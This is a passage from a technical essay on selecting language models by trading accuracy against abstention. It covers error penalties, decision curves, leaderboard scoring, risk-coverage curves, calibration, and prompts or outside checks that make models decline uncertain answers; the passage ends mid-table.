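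Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful human work should usually take the most powerful model available, because errors cost so much more than running it. The maths questions may have been in the models' training data, which could have inflated some of their scores. More importantly for a choice between an accurate model and a cautious one, they price abstention in theory but never test it in their experiments. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) does test it, by letting the smaller models in a chain abstain instead of only the last one. Averaged over six benchmarks, this raised the abstention rate by 4.1% and reduced running costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%.

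*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* also estimates the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis, starting from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. A US doctor faces a claim about once every 13.5 years, or once per 100,000 diagnoses, and two thirds of claims follow a real error. If one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong, then about one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a claim, and the average cost of an error is $500,000/1,500, or $333. The paper nevertheless rounds this to "about $1,000". The difference could change whether Argon is worth using. If a deferral costs $20, an error cost of $333 gives a penalty of about 16, at which Argon is worth using, but an error cost of $1,000 gives a penalty of 49, at which it is not.

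Both figures underestimate the harm because they include only what the doctor's side pays. They leave out the other 1,499 patients with a wrong diagnosis, however ill those patients become.

The error penalty excludes running costs and delay, which apply to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they need separate estimates. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists a wait of about 232 seconds before the model starts its answer. At $1 a minute, the price Zellinger and Thomson suggest for a hospital note-taking system, that wait costs about $3.90 per question. The fee for running the model is likely to matter less. At $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost $0.20.

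### When people disagree about the cost

A hospital's managers, nurses and patients may never agree on the cost of an injury. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced decision curve analysis, a method medicine can use in such disputes. They ask how likely a disease would have to be before a patient chose treatment, rather than asking for costs.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. At exactly 20% he is undecided between a one in five chance of missing a cancer and a four in five chance of an unnecessary biopsy. He must therefore think a missed cancer four times as bad. For a threshold probability p and a group of N patients, the net benefit of a policy is

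(true positives/N) − (false positives/N) × p/(1 − p).

To draw a decision curve, an analyst picks a threshold, counts everyone whose predicted risk reaches it as positive, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this over a range of thresholds. The analyst then plots net benefit against the threshold, and does the same for treating everybody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

Vickers and colleagues applied this to 740 men with raised levels of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Of these men, 192 had the disease. Biopsying every man finds 25.9 cancers per hundred men and causes 74.1 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 20%, each unnecessary biopsy subtracts a quarter of the benefit of finding one cancer, so the net benefit is 25.9 − 18.5, or 7.4. Using a statistical model to select men for biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds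 above about 10%, and a higher one than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. Vickers and colleagues thought most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. The model was the best option throughout that range, so doctors could adopt it without agreeing on an exact threshold.

The same method works for AI models that sometimes abstain. If correct answers replace true positives and wrong answers replace false positives, the net benefit is c − w × t/(1 − t). This is the score c − Lw, because t/(1 − t) equals L. Treating nobody corresponds to never answering.

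| Threshold (t) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61 | 45 | 0 |
| 70% | 51 | 43 | 0 |
| 80% | 31 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | −29 | 29 | 0 |
| 95% | −149 | 7 | 0 |
| 97% | −309 | −23 | 0 |

If everyone involved puts the threshold between 80% and 95%, they can choose Argon without agreeing on an exact figure. If their figures run from 60% to 90%, they need only settle whether the threshold is above or below about 76%. The table keeps each model at its published operating point, whereas the biopsy model selected different men at each threshold.

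The range of thresholds needs to be justified, or people will pick one that favours the model they prefer. For example, *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* examined risk thresholds from 5% to 20% for intervening to prevent bleeding after a tonsil operation. Published bleeding rates are mostly below 3.5%, so a lower threshold would mean treating patients at ordinary risk. The researchers thought it unreasonable not to act when the risk was above 20%.

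### The price inside a published score

Anyone who chooses a model by a published composite score accepts that score's penalty for errors. The net score uses a penalty of 1, with a 50% threshold that Kalai and colleagues call "not uniformly appropriate".

The price in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, is harder to see. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. A model therefore earns

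10c + 5(1 − w/(1 − c))

points of the Index's 100 from this benchmark. Accuracy seems to count for twice as much as caution, but the formula doesn't work out that way. The table applies the weights to two models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older question set.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 51% | 15% |
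| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 18.9 | 7.5 |
| Published net score | 43 | 42 |
| Index points for accuracy | 6.30 | 5.00 |
| Index points for non-hallucination | 2.45 | 4.25 |
| Total Index points | 8.75 | 9.25 |

Astra has the higher net score, but Argon has more Index points. The two models break even at a penalty of about 1.1, so the Index ranks them the same way as any penalty above that.

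No single penalty reproduces the Index for all models, however. Turning a small number of abstentions into wrong answers costs a model 5/(1 − c) points per unit of w, and turning them into correct answers earns 10 − 5w/(1 − c)² per unit of c. Dividing the loss by the gain gives an implied penalty of

1/(2(1 − c) − h),

where h is the hallucination rate. This comes to about 1.2 for Argon and 4.3 for Astra, so the Index charges Astra over three times as much for an extra error, measured in correct answers.

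The result is negative for Fable 5.2, which shows a flaw in the formula. With 79 correct answers, 12 wrong and 9 unanswered per hundred questions, the model earns 10.04 points. If it answered one of those 9 correctly instead of abstaining, it would earn 10.00. Its hallucination rate would rise from 12 out of 21 questions not answered correctly to 12 out of 20, and that increase would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Under the score c − Lw, an extra correct answer always raises the total.

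Some scores look much stricter but have an implied penalty of zero across tasks, because a task spoiled by an error scores the same as one the model never completed. According to Artificial Analysis, its AutomationBench-AA test of office workflows gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a guardrail, and its Harvey LAB-AA test of legal work gives none if the result contains a material hallucination.

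### Harms that nobody should trade for convenience

In the drug-dose example, a serious injury with its legal costs counts as much as 5,500 calls to the pharmacist, so under the cost rule it would be acceptable for one more patient to be injured if that saved 6,000 calls. Many people would reject that trade however many calls it saved, because they don't believe that small savings spread over thousands of people can justify seriously injuring one.

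The objection is weaker where deferrals can also injure people, as when a patient waits too long for a dose, because the hospital is then weighing injuries against injuries. But if a deferral only means that someone spends a few minutes searching, the objection is serious, and capping errors addresses it better than putting a price on them. The buyer sets a limit on the share of wrong answers and picks the model with the highest coverage among those that stay within it.

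| Limit on wrong answers per 100 questions | Choice under the limit | Penalties that lead to the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | Claude Fable 5.2 | Below 3.1 |
| From 2.2 to just under 12 | Gemini 4 Argon | 3.1 to 22 |
| Below 2.2 | No model | Above 22 |

The cap and the cost rule select different models whenever a buyer's limit and penalty fall in different rows. Either rule can be the more cautious one. With a limit of 5 and a penalty of 2, the cap selects Argon and the cost rule selects Fable 5.2. With a limit of 15 and a penalty of 9, the cap selects Fable 5.2 and the cost rule selects Argon, because a cap assigns no penalty to errors below the limit.

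A cap doesn't entirely avoid putting a price on harm, either. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain regularity conditions, choosing the cheapest system within a set of limits is equivalent to choosing by some set of prices. A buyer who picks Argon because of a limit of 5 makes the same choice as one with a penalty between 3.1 and 22.

The conditions suit a system with adjustable settings better than a short list of fixed models. Suppose a third model gave 55 correct answers and 5 wrong ones per hundred questions. A buyer who allowed at most 5 wrong answers per hundred would choose it, because it answers 60 questions and Argon answers about 50. But at every penalty for wrong answers, either Fable 5.2 or Argon scores higher, so a buyer using the cost rule would never choose it.

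A limit on the share of answers that are wrong also doesn't limit the number of people harmed. Five wrong answers per hundred queries is 50 a month for a clinic with a thousand monthly queries and 50,000 for a service with a million. Taken literally, the objection requires a limit of zero, which rules out every model that ever makes a mistake. A more workable rule would cap the number of errors that can cause serious injury, rather than their share, and apply the cost rule to all other errors.

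### When the deployer doesn't bear the cost

Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the deploying organisation would pay to avoid it, but that organisation may bear only a small part of the error's cost.

Suppose the hospital whose staff catch 90% of wrong doses faces a claim for only one serious injury in ten and then pays the full €110,000. An uncaught error costs it €550 on average instead of €5,500, which lowers E to €82. The hospital also doesn't bear the €5 of harm that delay causes patients, so its own D is €15. Counting only the hospital's costs gives a penalty of about 4.5, which favors Argon. Including everyone's costs raises the penalty to 28, which doesn't favor any model.

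The bias can also run the other way. A firm may be liable for its tool's mistakes but not for what users do after the tool declines to answer, so it leaves out the harm from the worse source they turn to. In the night-time example, that omission raises the penalty from about 12 to 35, and the firm would withdraw a tool that on balance protects patients. Users of a public helpline can also lose out when it abstains freely, because the afternoon they spend finding the answer doesn't appear in the helpline's budget.

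In decision-curve analysis, the person who would have the biopsy can choose the threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that this threshold differs between patients and between clinicians. But a deployer who runs one model at one operating point sets a single threshold for everyone, including people who would have chosen a different one and people who never used the model themselves, such as the nurse's patient.

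## Which model is better when both answer equally often?

At any given coverage, the better model is the one with the lower selective error, but leaderboards rarely show which one that is. They report one operating point per model, which depends on both the model's knowledge and how readily it answers. Out of every 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 91 and gets 12 wrong, while Gemini 4 Argon answers about 50 and gets 2 wrong. Argon may be better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or Fable 5.2 might do just as well if it answered only the 50 questions with its highest confidence scores. To find out, a buyer needs a confidence score for every answer.

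### A curve from ten answers

Suppose model B answers ten questions and attaches a confidence score to each answer. We draw its risk–coverage curve by sorting the answers from most to least confident, then calculating the selective error for the first answer, the first two, and so on through all ten.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
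| 97% | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 94% | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 91% | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 88% | right | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 84% | right | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | wrong | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 70% | right | 80% | 1 | 13% |
| 58% | wrong | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 45% | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Each row is a threshold the caller could choose. With a threshold of 70%, the caller accepts eight answers, one of them wrong. The curve plots the last column against the third. It usually rises with coverage, though it falls wherever the next answer accepted is right.

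*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots such a curve for a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of 10,000 test images, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

### Two curves that cross

Model A answers the same ten questions and gets eight right, one more than B. But its two errors rank fourth and seventh in confidence.

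| Coverage | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective error of A | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Selective error of B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 13% | 22% | 30% |

A is better if every question must get an answer. If staff can take two questions in ten, B is better.

The crossing also changes the break-even penalty. At full coverage, A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher at every error penalty. But a caller who can move the thresholds should compare each model at its own best point. With a penalty of 3, A's best score is 3 points, reached after three answers, and B's is 6 points, reached after six. When each model is used at its best point, A scores higher only at penalties below 1.

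Real models can cross in the same way. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 20 models 524 questions, and also asked whether it would keep or withdraw each answer and whether it would bet on it. The two replies together give four levels of confidence.

| Share of answers that are right | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
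|---|---|---|
| All answers | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Most confident 80% | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| Most confident 50% | 94.6% | 97.7% |

The lead at 80% coverage is only about five answers out of 419. Many answers also tie because there are four levels of confidence, so it is partly arbitrary which of them fall inside the 80%. The gap is wider at 50% coverage, where Gemini makes about 14 errors and Sonnet makes 6.

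AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a model ranks its own answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 50% means the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. In the invented example, A scores 50% and B scores 95%. In Cacioli's test, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72%, the highest of the 20 models, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 54%.

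Some models' signals were useless in their original form. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers and was equally accurate on those it kept and those it withdrew. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3% because its signal was backwards. Only 25% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 99% of those it withdrew. Reversing the signal would have given 99% accuracy on 82% of the questions, but only a test could reveal that it needed reversing.

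### Could Fable 5.2 match Argon at 50% coverage?

No published curve covers this pair, but the operating points show how well Fable 5.2's confidence scores would have to rank its answers to match Argon. A caller could keep only the 50 or so answers per hundred questions in which Fable is most confident. If the scores carried no information, about 7 of those answers would be wrong, compared with 2 for Argon. To match Argon, the scores would have to put about 10 of Fable's 12 errors among the 40 answers dropped.

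That takes an AUROC of at least about 71%, assuming errors become steadily more common as confidence falls. Only the best of Cacioli's 20 models reached that level, so Argon would probably keep its lead if Fable's scores were of ordinary quality. This comparison is rough because Cacioli used different questions and a coarse scale, and a finer score might rank Fable's answers better.

To reach 91% coverage, Argon would have to answer about 40 more questions, and we can't tell from its published results how often it would be right on them.

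### Summaries of the whole curve

Researchers often summarize the risk–coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective error over all coverages, so lower is better. In the example, A's AURC is 15.7% and B's is 7.9%.

A model that makes more errors tends to have a higher AURC, however well it ranks its answers. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC that the same answers would have if every error were ranked last. For a large test with error rate r at full coverage, that minimum is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). With only ten answers, it is better to calculate the minimum directly, which gives 3.1% for A and 6.5% for B. Subtracting it leaves an excess AURC of 12.6% for A and 1.4% for B. Most of A's AURC therefore comes from poor ranking, while most of B's comes from the number of errors it makes.

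Both measures have a serious fault in that they give too much weight to a single confident error. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this to the denominator of selective error, which is the number of answers given and is small when coverage is low. A's error in fourth place adds 2.3 times as much to its AURC as the error in seventh place.

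AURC can put models in the wrong order. On a standard set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that one method was more accurate than another and ranked its correct answers above its errors more reliably, yet the other had the better AURC. A handful of the first method's 446 errors accounted for most of the harm to its score, because they were among its most confident answers. Several of these confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the model may not have been at fault. Excess AURC has the same problem, and it doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either.

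Their alternative is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, AUGRC. It averages wrong answers as a share of all questions, w, instead of as a share of the answers given. The denominator stays the same at every coverage, and an error's weight falls evenly with its place in the order. With r again the error rate at full coverage,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × r(1 − r) + r²/2.

The first term is the price of poor ranking, and the second is what would remain with perfect ranking.

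| | Due to ranking | Due to accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Model B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

A therefore gives an average of 10 wrong answers per hundred questions over all coverages, and B gives 5.5. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

### Thresholds the deployer will never use

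AUGRC is a better average, but it still averages over every threshold, while a deployer runs the model at only one. Suppose an office can pass at most 20% of questions to its staff. Then only coverages of 80% and above matter, and over that range A and B both have an average selective error of about 22%. AURC makes B look twice as good because it also counts coverages of 40% and 50%, which the office can't use.

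Traub and colleagues recommend the full area for researchers developing methods, and suggest a partial area when some coverages are irrelevant. A buyer can usually skip the area. With a fixed coverage, the buyer can compare the models' selective errors at that coverage. With a limit on errors, the buyer can compare the coverage each model reaches within that limit. With a penalty L, the buyer can compare the highest value of c − Lw along each model's curve.

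The area also treats all errors as equal. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that two models with the same sequence of right and wrong answers have the same AURC, even if one of them makes its most dangerous errors with high confidence. When penalties vary, ranking answers by confidence alone gives the wrong order. With the earlier penalties of 21 for serious questions and 1 for ordinary ones, the model should withhold an answer to a serious question that is 95% likely to be right, but give an answer to an ordinary question that is 70% likely to be right.

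### Calibration is not ranking

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group.

A low calibration error is weak evidence about the curve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that states the same confidence for every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

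Fixing a model's calibration doesn't fix how it ranks its answers either. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 97% on a task where it was right 53% of the time. Rescaling brought the average down to 53%, but AUROC went from 64% to 62%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order doesn't change the curve. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, splits the gap between a real curve and the ideal one into five sources of error and finds, for the same reason, that calibration alone can't fix a bad ranking.

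Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, show how far accuracy and knowing when to abstain can diverge in small models. They trained three models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among listed options, and tested them on about 308,000 decisions in medicine, law, finance and general subjects.

| | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.27% | 0.64% | 1.00% |
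| Accuracy at full coverage | 83.1% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Share right at 80% coverage | 92.5% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Share right at 50% coverage | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| AURC | 3.40% | 3.08% | 2.52% |
| Excess AURC | 1.89% | 1.75% | 1.48% |

Of the three models, the largest had the worst calibration error but performed best at every coverage listed, and Yan and Guo recommend it for deferral by threshold. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest calibration error would have picked the worst of the three. This is a weak test of choosing by calibration error, though, because all three errors are small and the largest model was also the most accurate overall.

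After rescaling, the smallest model was also less well calibrated than its overall error of 0.28% suggested. Its errors in the separate fields ranged from 1.1% to 4.0%, but they largely cancelled out overall because the model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones.

Calibration scores from different models are hard to compare because they also depend on accuracy. If two models claim to be certain of every answer, the more accurate one gets the better score, even though both express the same confidence. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for accuracy in several ways, including comparing pairs of models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. With these controls, the ranking of the two models often reversed.

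Calibration still matters to a caller who applies Chow's rule directly to a model's confidence scores, because a model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time will answer too often. A caller with enough labelled test questions can instead find the score threshold at which the model reaches the required error rate, and then only the ranking of answers by score matters.

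### Where confidence scores come from

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer as it produces them. They require no extra computation, but they depend partly on wording, since a right answer can be phrased in many ways. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that most deployed models don't expose them.

**Stated confidence** is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Lei and colleagues tested it on five models, scoring each from 0 to 100 with a version of the area under the curve that allows for unequal costs. Stated confidence added 2.9 to 6.5 points over knowing only whether the model had answered or refused. On the two small models whose token probabilities they could read, those probabilities added 1.1 to 3.0 points, or 3.9 to 6.8 points when the prompt also asked for a stated confidence. Asking for stated confidence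 seems to improve the token probabilities themselves.

The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to give their confidence as a percentage on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Five models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, 0.103. A constant confidence of 82.7% would have given Gemini a score of 0.143, so its percentages did carry information. This is hard to reconcile with the useless signal Cacioli got from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The likeliest explanation is that the form of the question matters,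 and that a model that keeps nearly all its answers when its only options are to keep or drop each one can still express differences in confidence when asked for a percentage.

A caller can also make better use of a model's stated confidence than the model does. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' confidence still ranked their answers by likely correctness as well as before when the prompt raised the penalty for errors, but the models failed to abstain when the higher penalty called for it. A caller could have done better by rejecting answers whose stated confidence fell below a threshold.

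**Agreement between repeated answers** is measured by asking the same question several times and counting how often the most common answer appears. The evidence on whether it helps is mixed. With five answers per question, Lei and colleagues measured changes between −1.5 and +0.2 points on the two small models, but the double-answer check described earlier cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about two thirds. Repetition catches guesses that vary between attempts but misses errors the model makes every time, so its value probably depends on which kind is more common.

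**A separate verifier** judges the answer after the model has given it. The verifier can be the same model with a new prompt. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters. On school science questions, the verifier cut the error at 80% coverage from 37% to 27%, compared with using average token probabilities. The cut was smaller, from 44% to 40%, on questions designed around popular misconceptions, where a model that has learned the misconception will tend to approve its own mistake. On those questions, the total log-probability of the answer did better than the verifier, with an error of 38%.

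A different model is less likely to make the same mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports tests in which a second model read the first one's answer and scored how unexpected it was. Across 15 pairs of models, this score ranked answers by correctness better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The advantage was large on a test of general knowledge and slight on school mathematics.

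For long answers, the verifier can score each passage. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a small trained classifier that does this. Dropping the 20% of passages it rated most uncertain reduced the human-judged error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%.

### When the vendor exposes no scores

A vendor that hides token probabilities removes only one of these sources. The caller can still ask for a percentage, repeat the question, or have a second model check the answer. If the second model has open weights, the caller can read its token probabilities. Repeating the question or using a second model adds to the running cost and response time.

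The caller can also attach a scorer built for the task. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that describe images, including ones the caller can't retrain. An outside model compares the description with captions of similar images from a reference collection, and the caller rejects descriptions that match poorly. The method needs a suitable collection but no training. It did better than comparing the image and the description directly.

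The caller should choose the threshold on one set of labelled questions and check it on another. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one model appeared able to answer 12% of questions within a 5% error limit, but only 2% when the researchers fixed the threshold in advance. A single threshold can also work less well for some users than for others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that when one OpenAI model answered the half of the questions in each language that it was most confident about, 8% of its English answers and 29% of its Urdu answers were wrong.

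If no score passes such a test, the caller can't move either model along its curve by setting a threshold. The choice then depends on the models' existing operating points and the break-even penalty between them.

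## Can the more accurate model be made to abstain?

The more accurate model can often be made to abstain, but telling it how serious an error would be works poorly. Checks outside the model are more dependable, because the deployer sets the threshold. Training can also change how readily a model abstains, though for most commercial models only the vendor can do this training. A buyer who wants a model for its accuracy but is concerned about its errors should try instructions and outside checks before rejecting it.

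Turning down the model's reasoning doesn't make it better at abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' December results, Claude Fable 5.2 gave about 12 or 13 wrong answers per hundred at each of its three best settings. With less reasoning, it gave slightly fewer correct answers and about as many wrong ones.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The most direct approach is to tell the model how it will be scored. Kalai and colleagues did this in their *Nature* paper, where they tested Gemini 3 Pro and three other frontier models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The prompt included both the penalty for a wrong answer and the chance of being right below which the model should abstain. For a penalty of 3, that threshold was 75%.

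Moon notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) that all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough to score above zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the models were told to answer only when they had at least a 75% chance of being right. The models either overestimated their chances or didn't apply the rule.

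In other tests, models responded even less to the penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models school maths, medical exam and graduate science questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports much the same for penalties from 0.1 to 100. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

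The difference from the *Nature* result may come from the prompts. Kalai and colleagues gave the model the confidence threshold, whereas the other two tests gave it the penalty and left it to work out that, for example, a penalty of 25 calls for 96% confidence. But this is a guess, because the models and questions differed too.

A test by Zong, Li and colleagues (*I-CALM*, 2026) suggests that models don't do this arithmetic. They told GPT-5 mini the payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The thresholds in the table are calculated from these payoffs.

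| Payoff for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Correct threshold | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 28.5% |

With a hundredfold penalty for wrong answers, the model should have answered only when almost certain, yet 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. It abstained more when the reward for abstaining was large, but it still answered questions even when "I don't know" would have earned 40 times as much as a right answer.

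Models have a usable signal for when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted abstention in all four models it examined, and that stated confidence and token probabilities each added information the other lacked. So a model tends to abstain on the questions it is less sure of, but it mostly fails to adjust its confidence cutoff when the stakes change.

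### Small changes of wording

The form of the instruction can affect how often a model abstains far more than the threshold in it does. Moon tested 12 versions of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

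With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. A buyer who saw only the 91% might think the model was following a strict threshold, when it would have abstained about as often under a lax one.

Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, so they didn't have to estimate that likelihood themselves. On a scale where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. Moon tested small models, and the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold, so a buyer can't assume that a leading model would do this badly.

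Earlier turns in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models judged a claim against search results that neither supported nor refuted it. Gemma abstained 32 percentage points less often if the assistant had already stated the claim confidently. gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often if the user insisted on the claim, though this may partly be because the user was asking for confirmation that the search results couldn't provide. An abstention rate measured on single questions may therefore not hold in a chat.

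### What a better prompt can achieve

Zong and colleagues propose a prompt called I-CALM. It has three parts: a request for the model's confidence as well as its answer, a stated scoring rule (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and a list of five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The table compares I-CALM with a plain prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure.

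| Per 100 questions | Plain prompt: correct | Plain prompt: wrong | I-CALM: correct | I-CALM: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 | 44 | 48 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 66 | 22 | 23 |

GPT-5 mini lost about 9 right answers and avoided about 32 wrong ones, a net gain if the error penalty is above about 0.3.

All three parts of the prompt seem to help. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and 43% of its answers were wrong instead of 36%. When the prompt didn't ask for confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many answers it would have got right. Without the principles, 42% of its answers were wrong.

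Even so, with I-CALM, all three models would have scored higher under its own payoffs by never answering. Relative to the 0.4 for abstaining, a right answer gains 0.6 and a wrong one loses 1.4, so the error penalty is about 2.3. At that penalty, GPT-5 mini scores −10 per hundred questions, Gemini −5 and Llama −32, compared with zero for always abstaining.

A blunter prompt, which asked the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, did better on this measure for GPT-5 mini. The model gave about 23 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for a score of about +8. Zong and colleagues count this as excessive abstention. That is true for a buyer whose penalty is below 1, but above 1 the blunt prompt beats I-CALM. The same prompt made Llama abstain on 99.8% of questions, so a prompt that works for one model can be useless for another.

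### Putting a check around the model

An outside check withholds some of the model's answers without changing how the model answers. Kalai and colleagues' double-answer check is one of the easiest to add. The table applies the four penalties to the shares given earlier for Gemini 3 Pro when no scoring rule was stated.

| Points per 100 questions | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
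| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | −13 | −181 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with the check | 61 | 52 | 34 | −20 |

Without the check, using the model at a penalty of 3 is worse than using no model. The check makes the model useful at that penalty, but not at a penalty of 9. It requires a second answer and a comparison for every question, and it loses 10 right answers.

Suppose the check worked equally well on Claude Fable 5.2, withholding 14% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Fable would then give about 68 right answers and 4 wrong ones per hundred AA-Omniscience questions. At a penalty of 3, it would score 56, compared with 42 for Gemini 4 Argon without the check. If the check had the same effect on Argon, the break-even penalty between the two models would still rise from about 3 to about 8, and many buyers who would now choose Argon would be better off with Fable.

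That is a hypothesis for a buyer to test. Fable may repeat its mistakes more consistently than Gemini 3 Pro did, and the check would then miss them. Asking small models the same question several times also barely helped in the tests by Lei and colleagues.

Another option is to reject answers whose stated confidence is too low. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at penalties of 10 and above. All ten scored higher. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But none got above zero, so never answering would still have been better. Overconfidence is probably much of the reason. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence was 89%, with a calibration error of 50 percentage points.

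A deployer with labelled questions can correct for the model's overconfidence or train a separate component to judge its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods with instructing the model and with retraining it. The tests used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The first method, a filter, rescaled the probability the original model gave when asked whether its answer was true. The second, a selector, was an add-on to the same model, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

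| Method | Coverage | Selective error | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
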